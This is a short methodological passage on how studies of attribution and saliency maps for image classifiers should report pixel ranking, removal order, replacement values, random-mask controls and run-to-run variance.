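A study should state whether it ranked pixels by signed scores or by magnitude, and whether the maps explain a logit or a probability. SmoothGrad's results on ImageNet show how much the sign can matter. The study should also report results for both orders of removal. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that methods that score high on ROAR in one order often score low in the other.

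The report should also state the replacement value and any reference image that the attribution methods use. Picard and colleagues found that the replacement value can change the ranking, so testing at least two values is better than just reporting which one was used.

Random pixels alone are too weak a control, because a solid block removes much more evidence than scattered pixels do. A study should include both random pixels and random blocks at every level of removal, and report the total variation of each method's masks. Readers can then see whether a method beats random masks of similar smoothness.

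Finally, a study should report the spread across repeated runs and state what varied between them. In the KAFT test on STL-10, Integrated Gradients scored 42.57% and SmoothGrad 37.01%, with standard deviations of 5.08 and 2.32 over five runs. The 5.6-point lead is only about twice its standard error. Repeating the fine-tuning doesn't show how much the result would change with a different original network. For RISE, the repeats should include new random masks.
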